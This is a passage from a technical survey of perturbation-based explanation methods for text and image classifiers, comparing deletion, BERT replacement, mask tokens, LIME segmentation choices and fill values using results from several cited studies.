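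Sampling uses a language model to predict which words could fill the gap, then averages the classifier's scores over them, weighted by probability. Suppose the language model fills "The food was ___ bad" with "not", "really" and "too" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a sentiment classifier scores the three sentences 0.7, 0.05 and 0.1. The average is 0.445, so the importance of "not" is 0.7 − 0.445 = 0.255. If "The food was bad" scores 0.1, deletion gives an importance of 0.6. Sampling gives less than half that, mainly because "not" itself has a 0.6 probability of filling the gap.

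### What an unfamiliar input does to a score

Many researchers have worried that a text with missing or masked words is off-distribution. Hooker and colleagues stated this objection most concretely in 2019, arguing that when a model's performance drops after a removal, the cause could be either the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument too weak. They reply that for a single trained model, replacing the words is clearly what changed the prediction. A different model, trained on such texts, might have answered differently.

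Hase and colleagues' own objection concerns what people take a score to mean. A reader who sees a high score for "superb" assumes that the model learned from its data to treat the word as evidence. But if the training data contained nothing like the perturbed text, the model's output depends largely on choices made before training and on chance, such as the random initial values of its weights. They call such an explanation socially misaligned because it conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

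They illustrate this with a classifier for single words, trained on a sentiment dictionary and explained by replacing the word with a mask token. Every perturbed input is then the same lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. Suppose that "decent" scores 0.6, and that the lone mask token scores 0.4 after one training run and 0.7 after another. The influence score of "decent" then changes sign, from 0.2 to −0.1, although both runs gave the word itself the same score. Comparing "decent" with "awful" would still work, because the analyst subtracts the same number from both.

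To address this, Hase and colleagues change how the model is trained. Each training batch contains every text twice, once complete and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random, and both copies carry the same label. Perturbed texts are then no longer new to the model. Across six text-classification datasets, this training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. They also compared five ways of removing tokens (all those in the table, with the two special tokens counted as one). Some produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but the change in training helped much more than the choice of removal method.

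Training on shortened copies of the texts is not possible for an analyst who can only query a finished model, and it produces a somewhat different model than ordinary training would. The copies also keep their labels when the decisive words are gone. For example, "The food was" may still be labeled "positive". The model therefore learns to guess from fragments, and a word's low influence score may partly reflect a good guess made without that word.

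### BERT replacements compared with plain deletion

Another response to the objection is to make the perturbed text look natural. In 2020 Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalization, which does this with BERT, a language model from 2018 that learned by filling in hidden words. With $p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$ as the probability that BERT gives word $w$ in the gap, the score is

$$s_i = \ell\bigl(f(x)\bigr) - \ell\Bigl(\sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, w)\Bigr) $$

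Here $\ell$ is the logit, or log-odds, that ContextCite also uses (to base 2). Harbecke's thesis develops a closely related method called OLM. Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalization worked better than replacing words with zeros or the unknown-word token, but their figures came from one dataset and one measure, and they did not compare it with plain deletion.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the result and tested it much more widely. The researchers trained BERT-based classifiers on three datasets: SST-2 (sentences and phrases from film reviews), e-SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and MultiRC (reading comprehension, with about 300 tokens per example). To save time, they averaged over BERT's ten most likely words, which gave the same conclusions as the longer list Kim and colleagues had used.

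They used six measures. The first is the deletion score, over the top-ranked 20% of the text. The second does the same but puts BERT's likeliest word in each gap. The third and fourth remove or replace the top-ranked words throughout the dataset and train new classifiers on the result, which should do badly if the missing words mattered. The fifth compares the scores with words that people had highlighted. The sixth randomises the classifier's last layer and checks that the scores change, as they should if they depend on the classifier. The film-review results were:

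| Measure | Better when | Plain deletion | BERT replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, words deleted | Lower | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Average confidence, words replaced by BERT | Lower | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| Accuracy after retraining, top 10% deleted | Lower | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| Accuracy after retraining, top 10% replaced by BERT | Lower | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| Overlap with human highlights | Higher | 0.276 | 0.238 |
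| Scores that change sign after randomising | Higher | 71.4% | 62.3% |

BERT replacement comes first only on the measure that also uses BERT to fill the gaps, which Kim and colleagues had reported. On that measure it also came first of four methods on e-SNLI. When Pham and colleagues tested the methods by deleting words instead, BERT replacement came last on both datasets and plain deletion came first. Each measure favoured the method that removes words in the same way. This circularity is easy to miss because using natural-looking text in both the explanation and the test seems like extra care.

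BERT replacement had no advantage on the other four measures. In the retraining tests, which covered the top 10%, 20% and 30% of words, only one of six comparisons was statistically significant. It favoured deletion (p = 0.037), but one such result in six is not surprising by chance, so the methods are best regarded as tied. Both found words that mattered, since retrained classifiers still reached 89.2% when a random 10% of words was removed instead.

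Deletion agreed better with the human highlights than BERT replacement did on all three datasets. The difference was clearest on the long MultiRC texts, where deletion's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and coverage) was 0.23, against 0.09 for BERT replacement. Agreement with human highlights is weaker evidence, because a classifier may rely on words that no person would highlight. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that BERT replacement is better than leave-one-out by deletion, but they do not conclude that deletion is better.

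### Why more natural text did not help

One of the two reasons Pham and colleagues give is that deleting a single word does little harm. Deletion lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. Replacing the word using BERT lowered it by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points. The two methods differ by at most 1.3 points, and even that overstates the damage from unnatural text, because BERT often restores the original word and the information lost with it.

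This does not fully answer Hase and colleagues. Accuracy measures only whether the predicted label is right, while an influence score depends on the exact probability, which can change a lot without changing the label. A more direct check would be to train the same classifier from several random starting points and see whether the influence scores agree across runs.

The other reason is built into the formula. When BERT samples the original word, the classifier's answer does not change, so these cases add nothing to the score. On the probability scale,

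$$f(x) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, w) = \sum_{w \neq x_i} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\,\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}, w)\bigr] \le 1 - p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

If BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.81, the score cannot exceed 0.19, no matter how much the classifier depends on that word. BERT's top prediction was the original word for 49% of tokens in the film reviews, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC, and its average probability for these correct predictions was between 0.81 and 0.86.

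In one e-SNLI example, "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" contradicts "A group of people prepare cars for racing". People marked "hot" and "air" as important to the contradiction, but when "hot" is hidden, BERT predicts it with a probability of 0.9997, so the word scores almost zero. The scores for these words stayed near zero all three times Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer.

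The limit of 0.19 applies to differences in probability. Input marginalization uses log-odds, where the limit is looser if the classifier is very confident. A fall from 0.999 to 0.81 is small in probability, but it cuts the odds from 999:1 to about 4:1. A word is therefore certain to score near zero only if BERT can predict it almost perfectly, as it can with "hot" here.

A score near zero is a fair measure of the information that "hot" adds, because a reader could infer the word from the rest of the sentence. But it doesn't show whether this classifier reacts to "hot", since almost any classifier would produce the same score. Leaving the original word out of the average doesn't help much, because the remaining candidates have a combined probability of 0.0003 and would produce the implausible text that the method is meant to avoid.

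### When many words disappear at once

LIME deletes about half the words in a typical sample, and the damage is much greater. Accuracy on these samples fell by 16.4 points on film reviews, 25.7 on e-SNLI and 17.9 on MultiRC. Pham and colleagues therefore built a version of LIME that fills each gap with the word BERT finds likeliest. It beat ordinary LIME on every retraining comparison. For example, when the top 20% of words were deleted from the film reviews, the retrained classifiers were 72.2% accurate with the BERT version's rankings and 75.3% with ordinary LIME's (lower is better). Agreement with human highlights did not improve, with an overlap of 0.317 for the BERT version and 0.319 for ordinary LIME.

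For text, the case for replacing removed words depends on how many are removed. Sokol and Flach's claim holds up reasonably well for leave-one-out on short texts. It is much weaker for a surrogate fitted to sentences missing about half their words, which is the default approach of LIME, the method they examine most closely.

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, also replace several words at once. They decided against BERT after it kept producing the same few common words in early trials. Instead, they use a version of GPT-2, a language model that generates text, to fill each gap with one to seven tokens. Users can read the resulting sentences and judge how reasonable they are.

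The method gives each word two scores. Necessity measures how much the prediction changes when the word is replaced, alone or with others. Sufficiency measures how well the word maintains the prediction when other words change. For a good hate-speech detector, "women" in "I hate women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful. Balkır and colleagues found that the two scores for such group names were related to different kinds of false alarm, such as flagging a neutral sentence that names a group.

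The gap-filling model was trained only on neutral text, because otherwise it might complete a sentence about a minority with an insult, which the detector would correctly flag. Training on neutral text also makes replacing a word more likely to turn the prediction neutral than if the replacements were drawn from all text. The necessity score therefore compares a word with inoffensive alternatives, and it would be different with another source of replacements.

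### The dispute over mask tokens

Using a mask token takes less work than any of these methods, but researchers disagree about its effect. In their study of prompts, Qin and colleagues replace each hidden word with a mask token, which they call a "clean and consistent baseline" that introduces no off-distribution artefacts. Their description of the masking includes no measurement to support this.

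Mylonas and colleagues reject the mask token because it is too familiar to BERT, not because it is unfamiliar. BERT was trained to predict masked words, so masking a word may not remove its influence, and the word's score comes out too low. If they are right, masking "hot" in "hot air balloons" would have much the same effect as sampling a replacement for it, except that the replacement would happen inside the model, where the analyst cannot see it.

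Balkır and colleagues object that a classifier built on BERT has been trained a second time, on labelled texts without blanks. Masked sentences therefore resemble the original BERT's training data but are off-distribution for the classifier. The two objections conflict, and which matters more probably depends on how much the second round of training changed the model. Neither paper measures that change.

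The unknown-word token, which Mylonas and colleagues prefer, is hardly safer. Subword tokenizers can represent almost any word, so this token rarely appears in training and a model has little chance to learn its meaning. Pham and colleagues' results don't clearly support using it. On e-SNLI, even when BERT filled the gaps in the test, scores based on the unknown-word token did worse (0.364) than those based on deletion (0.333) or the padding token (0.324), where lower is better. On film reviews, the three did almost equally well.

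### From BERT to current language models

Nearly all this evidence comes from older models. Pham and colleagues tested only classifiers built on BERT, Mylonas and colleagues used BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, and Liu and colleagues used text classifiers with even older designs. Current language models mostly learn to predict the next token from the ones before it and aren't trained to fill in blanks. There is therefore less reason to worry that they will guess a masked word, but also less reason to expect them to treat a mask token as a blank. Deletion needs no special symbol, and deleting whole sentences from a prompt, as ContextCite does, usually leaves grammatical text.

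Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much strong word effects change between near-identical prompt templates in 50 open models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Their index is the average relative change, from 0 (no change) to a maximum of 2. It ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the most stable model, to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were more stable, and effects that involved many words were the least stable in every such comparison they report.

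They interpret this as instability in how the models represent complex patterns, but the mask token could also explain it. Their formula for the effect of a set of words combines 16 model outputs for four words and 1,024 for ten. If each output on a masked prompt contains an independent arbitrary error, the errors partly cancel, but the typical error in the sum is still 4 times as large as the error in a single output for four words, and 32 times as large for ten. Arbitrary answers to masked prompts would therefore also make the largest combinations look the least stable. Repeating the study with deletion or sampled words instead of the mask token would help separate the two explanations.

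## How the segmentation of an image limits what an explanation can show

Spaces separate most words in a text, but a grid of pixels has no such markers between the parts of a photograph. An algorithm, a trained network or a person has to divide the image into segments before the analyst can compute any score, and the explanation can then refer only to those segments.

### Grids, SLIC and quickshift

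The simplest segmentation method cuts the image into equal rectangles. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, a 7 × 7 grid gives 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide. The grid does not depend on what the image shows, so a boundary may run through the middle of a face.

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) starts from a grid and adapts it to the colours. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, describe how it works:

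1. Place $k$ centres at a regular spacing of $S = \sqrt{N/k}$, where $N$ is the number of pixels. For 49 centres on the picture above, $S$ is 32.
2. Move each centre to the point in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that it doesn't sit on an edge.
3. Assign each pixel to the closest centre, considering only centres whose search window, $2S$ pixels wide, contains the pixel. That leaves about four candidates instead of 49.
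4. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the centres barely move, then attach stray fragments to a neighbouring segment.

"Closest" here combines the difference in colour, $d_c$, with the distance on the picture, $d_s$:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

The analyst sets $m$, which controls how compact the segments are. Suppose a pixel differs in colour by 10 from centre A and by 2 from centre B, and lies 16 pixels from A and 24 from B. With $m = 10$, the combined distances to A and B are 11.2 and 7.8, so the pixel joins B. With $m = 20$, they are 14.1 and 15.1, so it joins A. Segments therefore follow colour edges and have ragged outlines when $m$ is low, and stay close to the original squares when it is high.

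Quickshift, LIME's default for images, treats each pixel as a point with a colour and a position, and estimates how densely other points surround it. It then links each pixel to the nearest one in a denser area and cuts the links that are too long. Pixels that remain connected form a segment. The analyst can set the scale of the density estimate and the maximum link length, but not the number of segments. A plain sky may become one huge segment, while a page of print breaks into many small ones.

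The comparisons below also include two older algorithms. Felzenszwalb's method merges neighbouring pixels when the difference between them is small compared with the differences inside their groups, which produces segments of very different sizes. Watershed treats strong colour changes as ridges in a landscape and floods the landscape from chosen starting points, so that each basin becomes a segment.

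### Segments from a trained network or a user's hand

All of these algorithms work from colour and position and do not recognise objects such as a dog or a guitar. Segment Anything, a network trained on a large collection of images to outline objects, can supply boundaries closer to those a person would draw. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) builds it into a version of LIME called DSEG-LIME.

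DSEG-LIME lays a grid of 32 × 32 points over the image and has a network outline whatever it finds at those points. The outlines can overlap, since one may enclose a car and another its door. LIME needs segments that do not overlap, so DSEG-LIME discards outlines of fewer than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree. If 1,900 of a door's 2,000 pixels lie inside the car, the overlap is 0.95 and the door goes below the car in the tree. DSEG-LIME uses only the top level of the tree and assigns any leftover pixels to the nearest segment. A user who wants more detail can have it split the most influential segments into their parts and compute the scores again.

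A person can also draw the outlines. In LIMEcraft, which Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) designed partly for medical images, the user traces a region or uploads a finished mask, such as a radiologist's outline of a lesion. The software divides the areas inside and outside the outline separately, so no segment crosses it, and the user chooses how many segments each area gets. In one skin photograph, the quickshift algorithm had divided the lesion into only two parts and the healthy skin around it into much smaller ones, so the most interesting area had the least detail.

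### One score for every pixel in a segment

Each segment is either fully visible or fully hidden in a perturbed image. The model's outputs therefore cannot separate the effects of two pixels in the same segment, and the explanation gives both the same score. More samples do not help, because they also show or hide the two pixels together.

When a segment is too large, its score can combine opposing effects. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.80 for "husky", and one segment contains both the dog's muzzle and a ball. Hiding only the muzzle would lower the probability to 0.50, and hiding only the ball would raise it to 0.95. If the two effects add up, hiding the whole segment lowers the probability to 0.65, which gives a leave-one-out score of 0.15. The explanation then shows a segment that weakly supports the label, although the segment contains strong evidence for the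 label and weaker evidence against it.

Knab and colleagues give a real example in which a network labelled a cross between a horse and a zebra "zebra". When the whole animal was one segment, DSEG-LIME highlighted all of it, which doesn't explain why the network preferred "zebra" to "sorrel", its label for a chestnut horse. In a second round, which treated the animal's parts as separate segments, DSEG-LIME highlighted only the striped patches.

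Small segments have the opposite problem. Suppose the flank of an ordinary zebra covers four segments, and the network gives "zebra" 0.95. It still gives 0.94 when any one of them is hidden, because the other three show the same stripes, but only 0.20 when all four are hidden. Leave-one-out then assigns 0.01 to each segment, or 0.04 in total, although hiding the whole flank lowers the score by 0.75. This is the same redundancy as in "1 OR 1", and it is common in images. Sokol and Flach cite the high correlation between adjacent segments as a reason the fineness of the segmentation can matter so much. Random samples that hide many segments at once reduce the problem, since some of them hide the whole flank.

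Finer segments also reduce how much of the image an explanation shows, because LIME usually highlights a fixed number of segments. Five out of 20 cover about a quarter of an image, and five out of 100 about a twentieth. In *MOXIE*, Chowdhury and Dubey (2026) cut medical images into about 100 segments and showed the classifier only LIME's top five, with everything else black. In their two example images, the classifier's confidence fell from 0.99 to almost zero for a skin lesion and from 1.00 to zero for a blood cell. Part of the fall may come from the black area, since an image that is 95% black is very different from those the classifier was trained on, but a reader would still be wrong to take the five segments as the whole basis of the prediction.

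It is possible to give pixels within a segment different scores, but only by blending. Pihlgren and Främling took this idea from RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), a method that fades each hidden segment out towards its edges, so that hiding a segment also slightly changes pixels just beyond it. A pixel's score is then a weighted average of the segments' scores:

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s w_s M_s^p}{\sum_s M_s^p}$$

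Here $w_s$ is the score of segment $s$, and $M_s^p$ is how strongly hiding that segment changes pixel $p$. A pixel near a border that takes 60% of its weight from a segment scoring 0.3 and 40% from one scoring 0.1 gets a score of 0.22. The resulting heat map looks smooth and much more detailed than the segments, but the network was never tested on any pixel separately. The formula assumes that importance changes gradually across a border.

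### Over 300 ways to explain the same photographs

Pihlgren and Främling wanted to know which step in the procedure makes one explanation better than another. Studies normally compare complete methods, each with its own segments, samples and formula, so a difference in quality could come from any of the three. They tested more than 300 combinations of these choices on three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), using the first image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The tests took nearly a billion model calls.

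With random sampling and the largest sample size, four ways of computing the scores performed almost equally well on the insertion-minus-deletion measure. The linear surrogate reached 25.8%, the Kernel SHAP formula 24.0%, and two simpler formulas 25.6% each. Of these two, RISE's formula averages the model's output over the samples where a segment is visible, while prediction difference analysis (PDA) subtracts the average output with the segment hidden from the original prediction. If the analyst could try every on/off vector, these two would always rank the segments identically.

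The next table gives results for a 7 × 7 grid and for SLIC with 49 centres, both with the same smoothing. The values are lower because they are averages over all ways of sampling, including the poor ones.

| Segments | One score per | PDA | Linear surrogate | Kernel SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Segment | 14.9% | 15.0% | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| Grid | Pixel | 16.5% | 16.8% | 16.7% | 17.8% |
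| SLIC | Segment | 17.1% | 17.4% | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| SLIC | Pixel | 17.6% | 18.2% | 18.3% | 18.8% |

Replacing the grid with SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points when each segment has one score. Per-pixel scores add 1.6 to 2.1 points on the grid but only 0.5 to 0.8 on SLIC. Presumably blending partly corrects for arbitrarily placed boundaries, which are less of a problem with SLIC. Within any row, the four formulas differ by at most 1.3 points.

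The paper's title claims that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the choice of method, and the averages for these four formulas support this, though not by a wide margin. The sampling scheme matters more than either, since hiding one segment at a time gave only 13.3%. The formulas are also not interchangeable under every sampling scheme. With 400 samples that hid either very few segments or nearly all of them, PDA scored 9.0% and Kernel SHAP 17.3%.

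### Scanned documents

SLIC and quickshift were designed for photographs, where a patch of similar colour often belongs to one object. A scanned invoice is nearly all black and white, and its meaning lies in the text and its arrangement. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for LIME.

They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused. In each sample, every segment was either left visible or turned black with equal probability, and the number of samples ranged from 100 to 8,000. Besides quickshift and SLIC, they tried text boxes (the rectangles that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text), a plain grid, and several combinations of text boxes and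 grid, in which the text boxes stay whole and the grid divides only the remaining area.

Agreement in the table is the average rank correlation between the scores from repeated runs, where 1 means the same ranking every time. The last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

| Segmentation | Agreement | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
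| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes, rest as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Text boxes, 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes, 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
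| Text boxes, 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes, 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

Text boxes have the best insertion and deletion scores, and far better agreement than quickshift. Quickshift has a respectable deletion score but a poor insertion score. The network's confidence is low on average whether the segments ranked most important are removed first or restored first, so the ranking contains almost no information. The low deletion score probably means only that a few black patches anywhere on the page are enough to lower this network's confidence.

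The fifth row differs from the text boxes alone only in making the rest of the page one more segment, yet the insertion score drops from 0.764 to 0.179. Telnoff and colleagues do not discuss the drop or say how they treated the rest of the page when only the text boxes were segments. One possible cause is that half the samples now have a black page behind the text. Each box's coefficient then averages its effects on a normal page and a black one, much as the coefficient of "bad" averaged its effects with and without "not". Whether the rest of the page is hidden could also account for much of the variation in the network's output, which would explain why this row has both the highest R² and the worst ranking.

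R² can be misleading in the other rows as well. A linear surrogate with many coefficients can partly fit random noise. With 300 segments and 1,000 samples, it would reproduce about 30% of the variation in pure noise if the analyst measured R² on the samples used for the fit. The paper does not specify whether R² was measured on separate samples. Quickshift's higher R², 0.389 against 0.218 for SLIC, may therefore be due to a larger number of segments rather than a better explanation.

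### A shortcut through identification codes

Many RVL-CDIP documents carry printed identification codes that differ between categories. According to earlier research that Telnoff and colleagues cite, classifiers rely on these codes in a quarter to a half of their predictions, and standard LIME explanations don't reveal this. An explanation should expose this fault, because a network that relies on the code instead of the rest of the document would be useless on an invoice from anywhere else.

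Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. When the segments were text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important segment in 15 of them. When SLIC produced the segments, the code was among the top five in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71. They explain that a code covers a tiny area, so SLIC usually merges it with blank paper or splits it across several segments, while a text box contains little besides the code.

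The comparison is one-sided because it starts from the documents where text boxes put the code first, so it leaves out any where SLIC found the code and the text boxes missed it. Telnoff and colleagues also don't black out the code in these 15 documents to confirm that the prediction changes, which would have taken one extra model call per document. But the earlier evidence of the shortcut did not come from text boxes, and 15 out of 60 is consistent with it. The finding is probably right, though the sample is too small to show how often SLIC hides the shortcut.

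### The number of segments or their meaning

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segments should match the structure of the document, but their own results give reason to doubt that structure explains the better agreement between runs. The highest agreement, 0.975, came from the 4 × 4 grid, which has only 16 segments and cuts through text wherever its lines fall. As the grid around intact text boxes gets finer, agreement falls at each step, and at 10 × 10 it is already below SLIC's. In their plot of individual images, agreement also fell as the number of segments rose.

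For a fixed number of samples, dividing an image into more segments makes their ranking less reliable. This follows from a rough calculation that doesn't depend on what the segments depict. When each segment is visible in half the samples, the random error of a coefficient is about $2s/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $s$ is the typical size of the surrogate's residuals. With $s = 0.1$ and 1,000 samples, the error is about 0.006. If the segments share a total effect of 0.8, then 16 segments have an average effect of 0.05, eight times the error, and their ranking will be much the same in every run. With 300 segments, the average effect is 0.0027, less than half the error, and most of the ranking is noise.

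Studies that keep the number of segments constant help separate the two explanations. Knab and colleagues adjusted SLIC, quickshift, Felzenszwalb's method and watershed to give about as many segments as Segment Anything, which averaged 21 per image. The scores then varied almost equally between repeated runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.010 for DSEG-LIME and 0.011 or 0.012 for the others. Their study used photographs and a different measure, but it did not show the large differences in stability that Telnoff and colleagues found.

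Whether segments match meaningful parts of an image, or at least where their boundaries fall, seems to matter for finding the pixels that the network relies on. SLIC beat the grid in Pihlgren and Främling's tests, where both had about 49 segments. On documents, text boxes had a much better insertion score than the 4 × 4 grid (0.764 against 0.589), although the grid gave more stable rankings. The document comparison is weaker evidence because segment size also affects insertion and deletion scores. A cleaner test would give each page a grid with as many cells as it has text boxes, but Telnoff and colleagues did not run this test or list how many segments each method produced.

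Even when algorithms divide an image into the same number of segments, counting the segments an explanation keeps can also mislead if they differ in size. Chowdhury and Dubey used about 100 segments with each of four algorithms and searched for small sets of segments that preserved the prediction. Judged by the number of segments kept, watershed and Felzenszwalb's method appeared to need the least evidence. In the example images, however, the few segments they kept were large and together covered more of the picture than those kept with SLIC.

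### From malaria cells to whole objects

Doubts about quickshift as LIME's default go back to at least 2019, when Schallner and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise malaria in images of blood cells, with a test accuracy of 96.4%. They picked 100 infected cells that each had a single visible sign of the parasite, and the network classified 85 of them correctly. For those 85, they compared LIME's top segment with an area marked by hand, using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

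With its default settings, quickshift reached an overlap of 0.52, compared with 0.86 for Felzenszwalb's method, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for a compact form of watershed. But Schallner and colleagues had tuned the other three methods to maximize this overlap, and when they tuned quickshift the same way, its overlap rose to 0.89. Most of the apparent gap came from quickshift's default settings, which did not suit the images. The researchers concluded that the best algorithm depends on the task, and that compact watershed might do badly where the important regions are large and uneven.

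DSEG-LIME is a later method that tries to solve the same problem with better boundaries. Knab and colleagues tested it on 100 images, mostly photographs, with the network EfficientNetB4 and 256 samples per explanation. Each explanation highlighted up to three segments. When they hid these segments, the prediction changed in 72 images with DSEG-LIME, 44 with watershed and 39 with SLIC. The methods differed little when only the highlighted segments were shown, as the prediction stayed the same in 77 images with DSEG-LIME, 79 with watershed and 74 with SLIC.

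DSEG-LIME's highlighted segments covered 17% of the picture on average, against 15% for SLIC and 12% for watershed, and hiding a larger area is more likely to change a prediction. But two percentage points of area can hardly explain the whole difference between 72 and 39. On another network, ConvNeXt, DSEG-LIME's lead shrank to 67 against 64, even though its segments again covered more of the picture (23% against 19%). In a test that removed segments one by one until the predicted class changed, plain LIME did worse with DSEG segments than with SLIC segments (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better), but three modified versions of LIME did better with DSEG segments.

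The second, finer round gives some evidence for the redundancy problem. When DSEG-LIME split the main object into parts and highlighted the most important ones, hiding them changed the prediction in 45 images instead of 72, although the highlighted area was nearly the same (16%). The network could often still recognise the object from the parts that stayed visible.

In the user study, 87 people saw explanations of 20 of the images, made with each of the five kinds of segments. DSEG-LIME had the highest average rating, 4.16 out of 5, followed by Felzenszwalb's method with 3.25 and SLIC with 3.01. Quickshift came last with 1.99. DSEG-LIME received 1,042 of the 1,740 top ratings. The instructions asked participants to rank the pictures by how well they explained the predicted concept. A neat cut-out of an airplane explains "airplane" very well to a person, whether or not the network used the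 whole airplane. So the study supports the claim that people prefer object-shaped segments, but participants could not judge whether the explanations showed what the network used.

Segment Anything can also fail to divide an image. For a photograph of a hermit crab that blended into the sand, it returned the whole image as one segment, so LIME had nothing to compare. SLIC always divides the image, and LIME could still produce an explanation using its segments.

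### Parts that people recognise and features that a network uses

A network may rely on features that have no outline, such as the texture of fur, a faint pattern across the whole image, or the position of one object relative to another. An explanation made of whole objects will still give each object a score, and readers will naturally assume that the network recognised the object. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may seem intuitive and still not reflect how the model works. Judging an explanation by its overlap with human markings has the same weakness. A correct explanation would have scored badly if Schallner and colleagues' network had been reacting to a stain on the slide instead of the parasite.

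Recognisable segments are still useful, because an analyst who learns that cell 11 of a grid is important has to work out what in that cell mattered. The identification codes suggest a distinction between parts that people can recognise and parts that they expect to matter. Nobody who classifies invoices would think of the code as evidence, but the text boxes exposed it because the software drew a box around every piece of text it found, regardless of relevance.

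User-drawn outlines are riskier in this respect. Hryniewska and colleagues warn that people do not mark what they do not expect to be important, such as a lesion they have not noticed. LIMEcraft also divides the rest of the image, so an overlooked lesion can still receive a score, but it may share a segment with healthy tissue. In their survey, 20 users rated LIMEcraft above LIME on every question and especially valued being able to choose the segments, though they disagreed about whether they would use it again. LIMEcraft's explanations of ten handwritten digits also changed less than LIME's when the researchers added strong noise. This is unsurprising because the hand-drawn outline stayed fixed while the noise changed the automatic segments.

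Segmenting an image only into text boxes also limits the explanation, because logos, ruled lines and empty margins never receive a score. A network that recognised forms by their ruled lines would then appear to rely on words.

An analyst can guard against such errors by explaining the same prediction with two different segmentations, such as text boxes and a grid of similar fineness. If the same area stands out in both, the boundaries are less likely to have produced the result. The original version of RISE similarly varies the segmentation within a single run, shifting its grid by a few pixels from sample to sample so that the same pixels are not always at the centre of a segment. Pihlgren and Främling had to leave this shifting out of their comparison because the other formulas need fixed segments.

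## What a hidden image segment is replaced with

After choosing an image's segments, an analyst must decide what to replace the hidden ones with. For a linear model, we can use simple algebra to calculate how much this choice alone can change a score.

### The fill in a linear model

Suppose a model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$$

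Here $x_u$ is the brightness of pixel $u$, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and $\lambda_u$ is its weight. To hide segment $J$, the analyst gives each of its pixels a fill value $r_u$. The pixels outside $J$ keep their values and cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

$$s_J = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus J}) = \sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u\,(x_u - r_u)$$

The score is therefore the sum of each pixel's weight times the difference between its original value and the fill. Take an invented segment of snow with a uniform brightness of 0.95, whose weights add up to 0.4:

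| Fill | Fill value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 |
| White | 1 | 0.4 × (−0.05) = −0.02 |
| The segment's own mean | 0.95 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

All four rows use the same model and photograph, but the snow looks like strong evidence, weak evidence, slight counter-evidence or no evidence, depending on the row.

The effect of the fill colour depends on the segment's total weight. Making a uniform fill brighter by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 times that total. If the positive and negative weights cancel, as they might in a stripe detector, every uniform colour gives the same score. Filling a segment with its own mean colour removes the pattern inside it but keeps its average brightness, so this can show that a model relies on the texture of fur, but not that it relies on the whiteness of snow.

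In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved that as the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficients for a linear model approach the same sum, whatever the bandwidth. They checked this on a handwritten digit, using a model whose largest weights were in the lower right corner. The segment in that corner was already black, so replacing it with black gave it a score of zero.

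They also derive a result for any model with bounded outputs. When the bandwidth is very large, the coefficient of segment $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\bigr)$$

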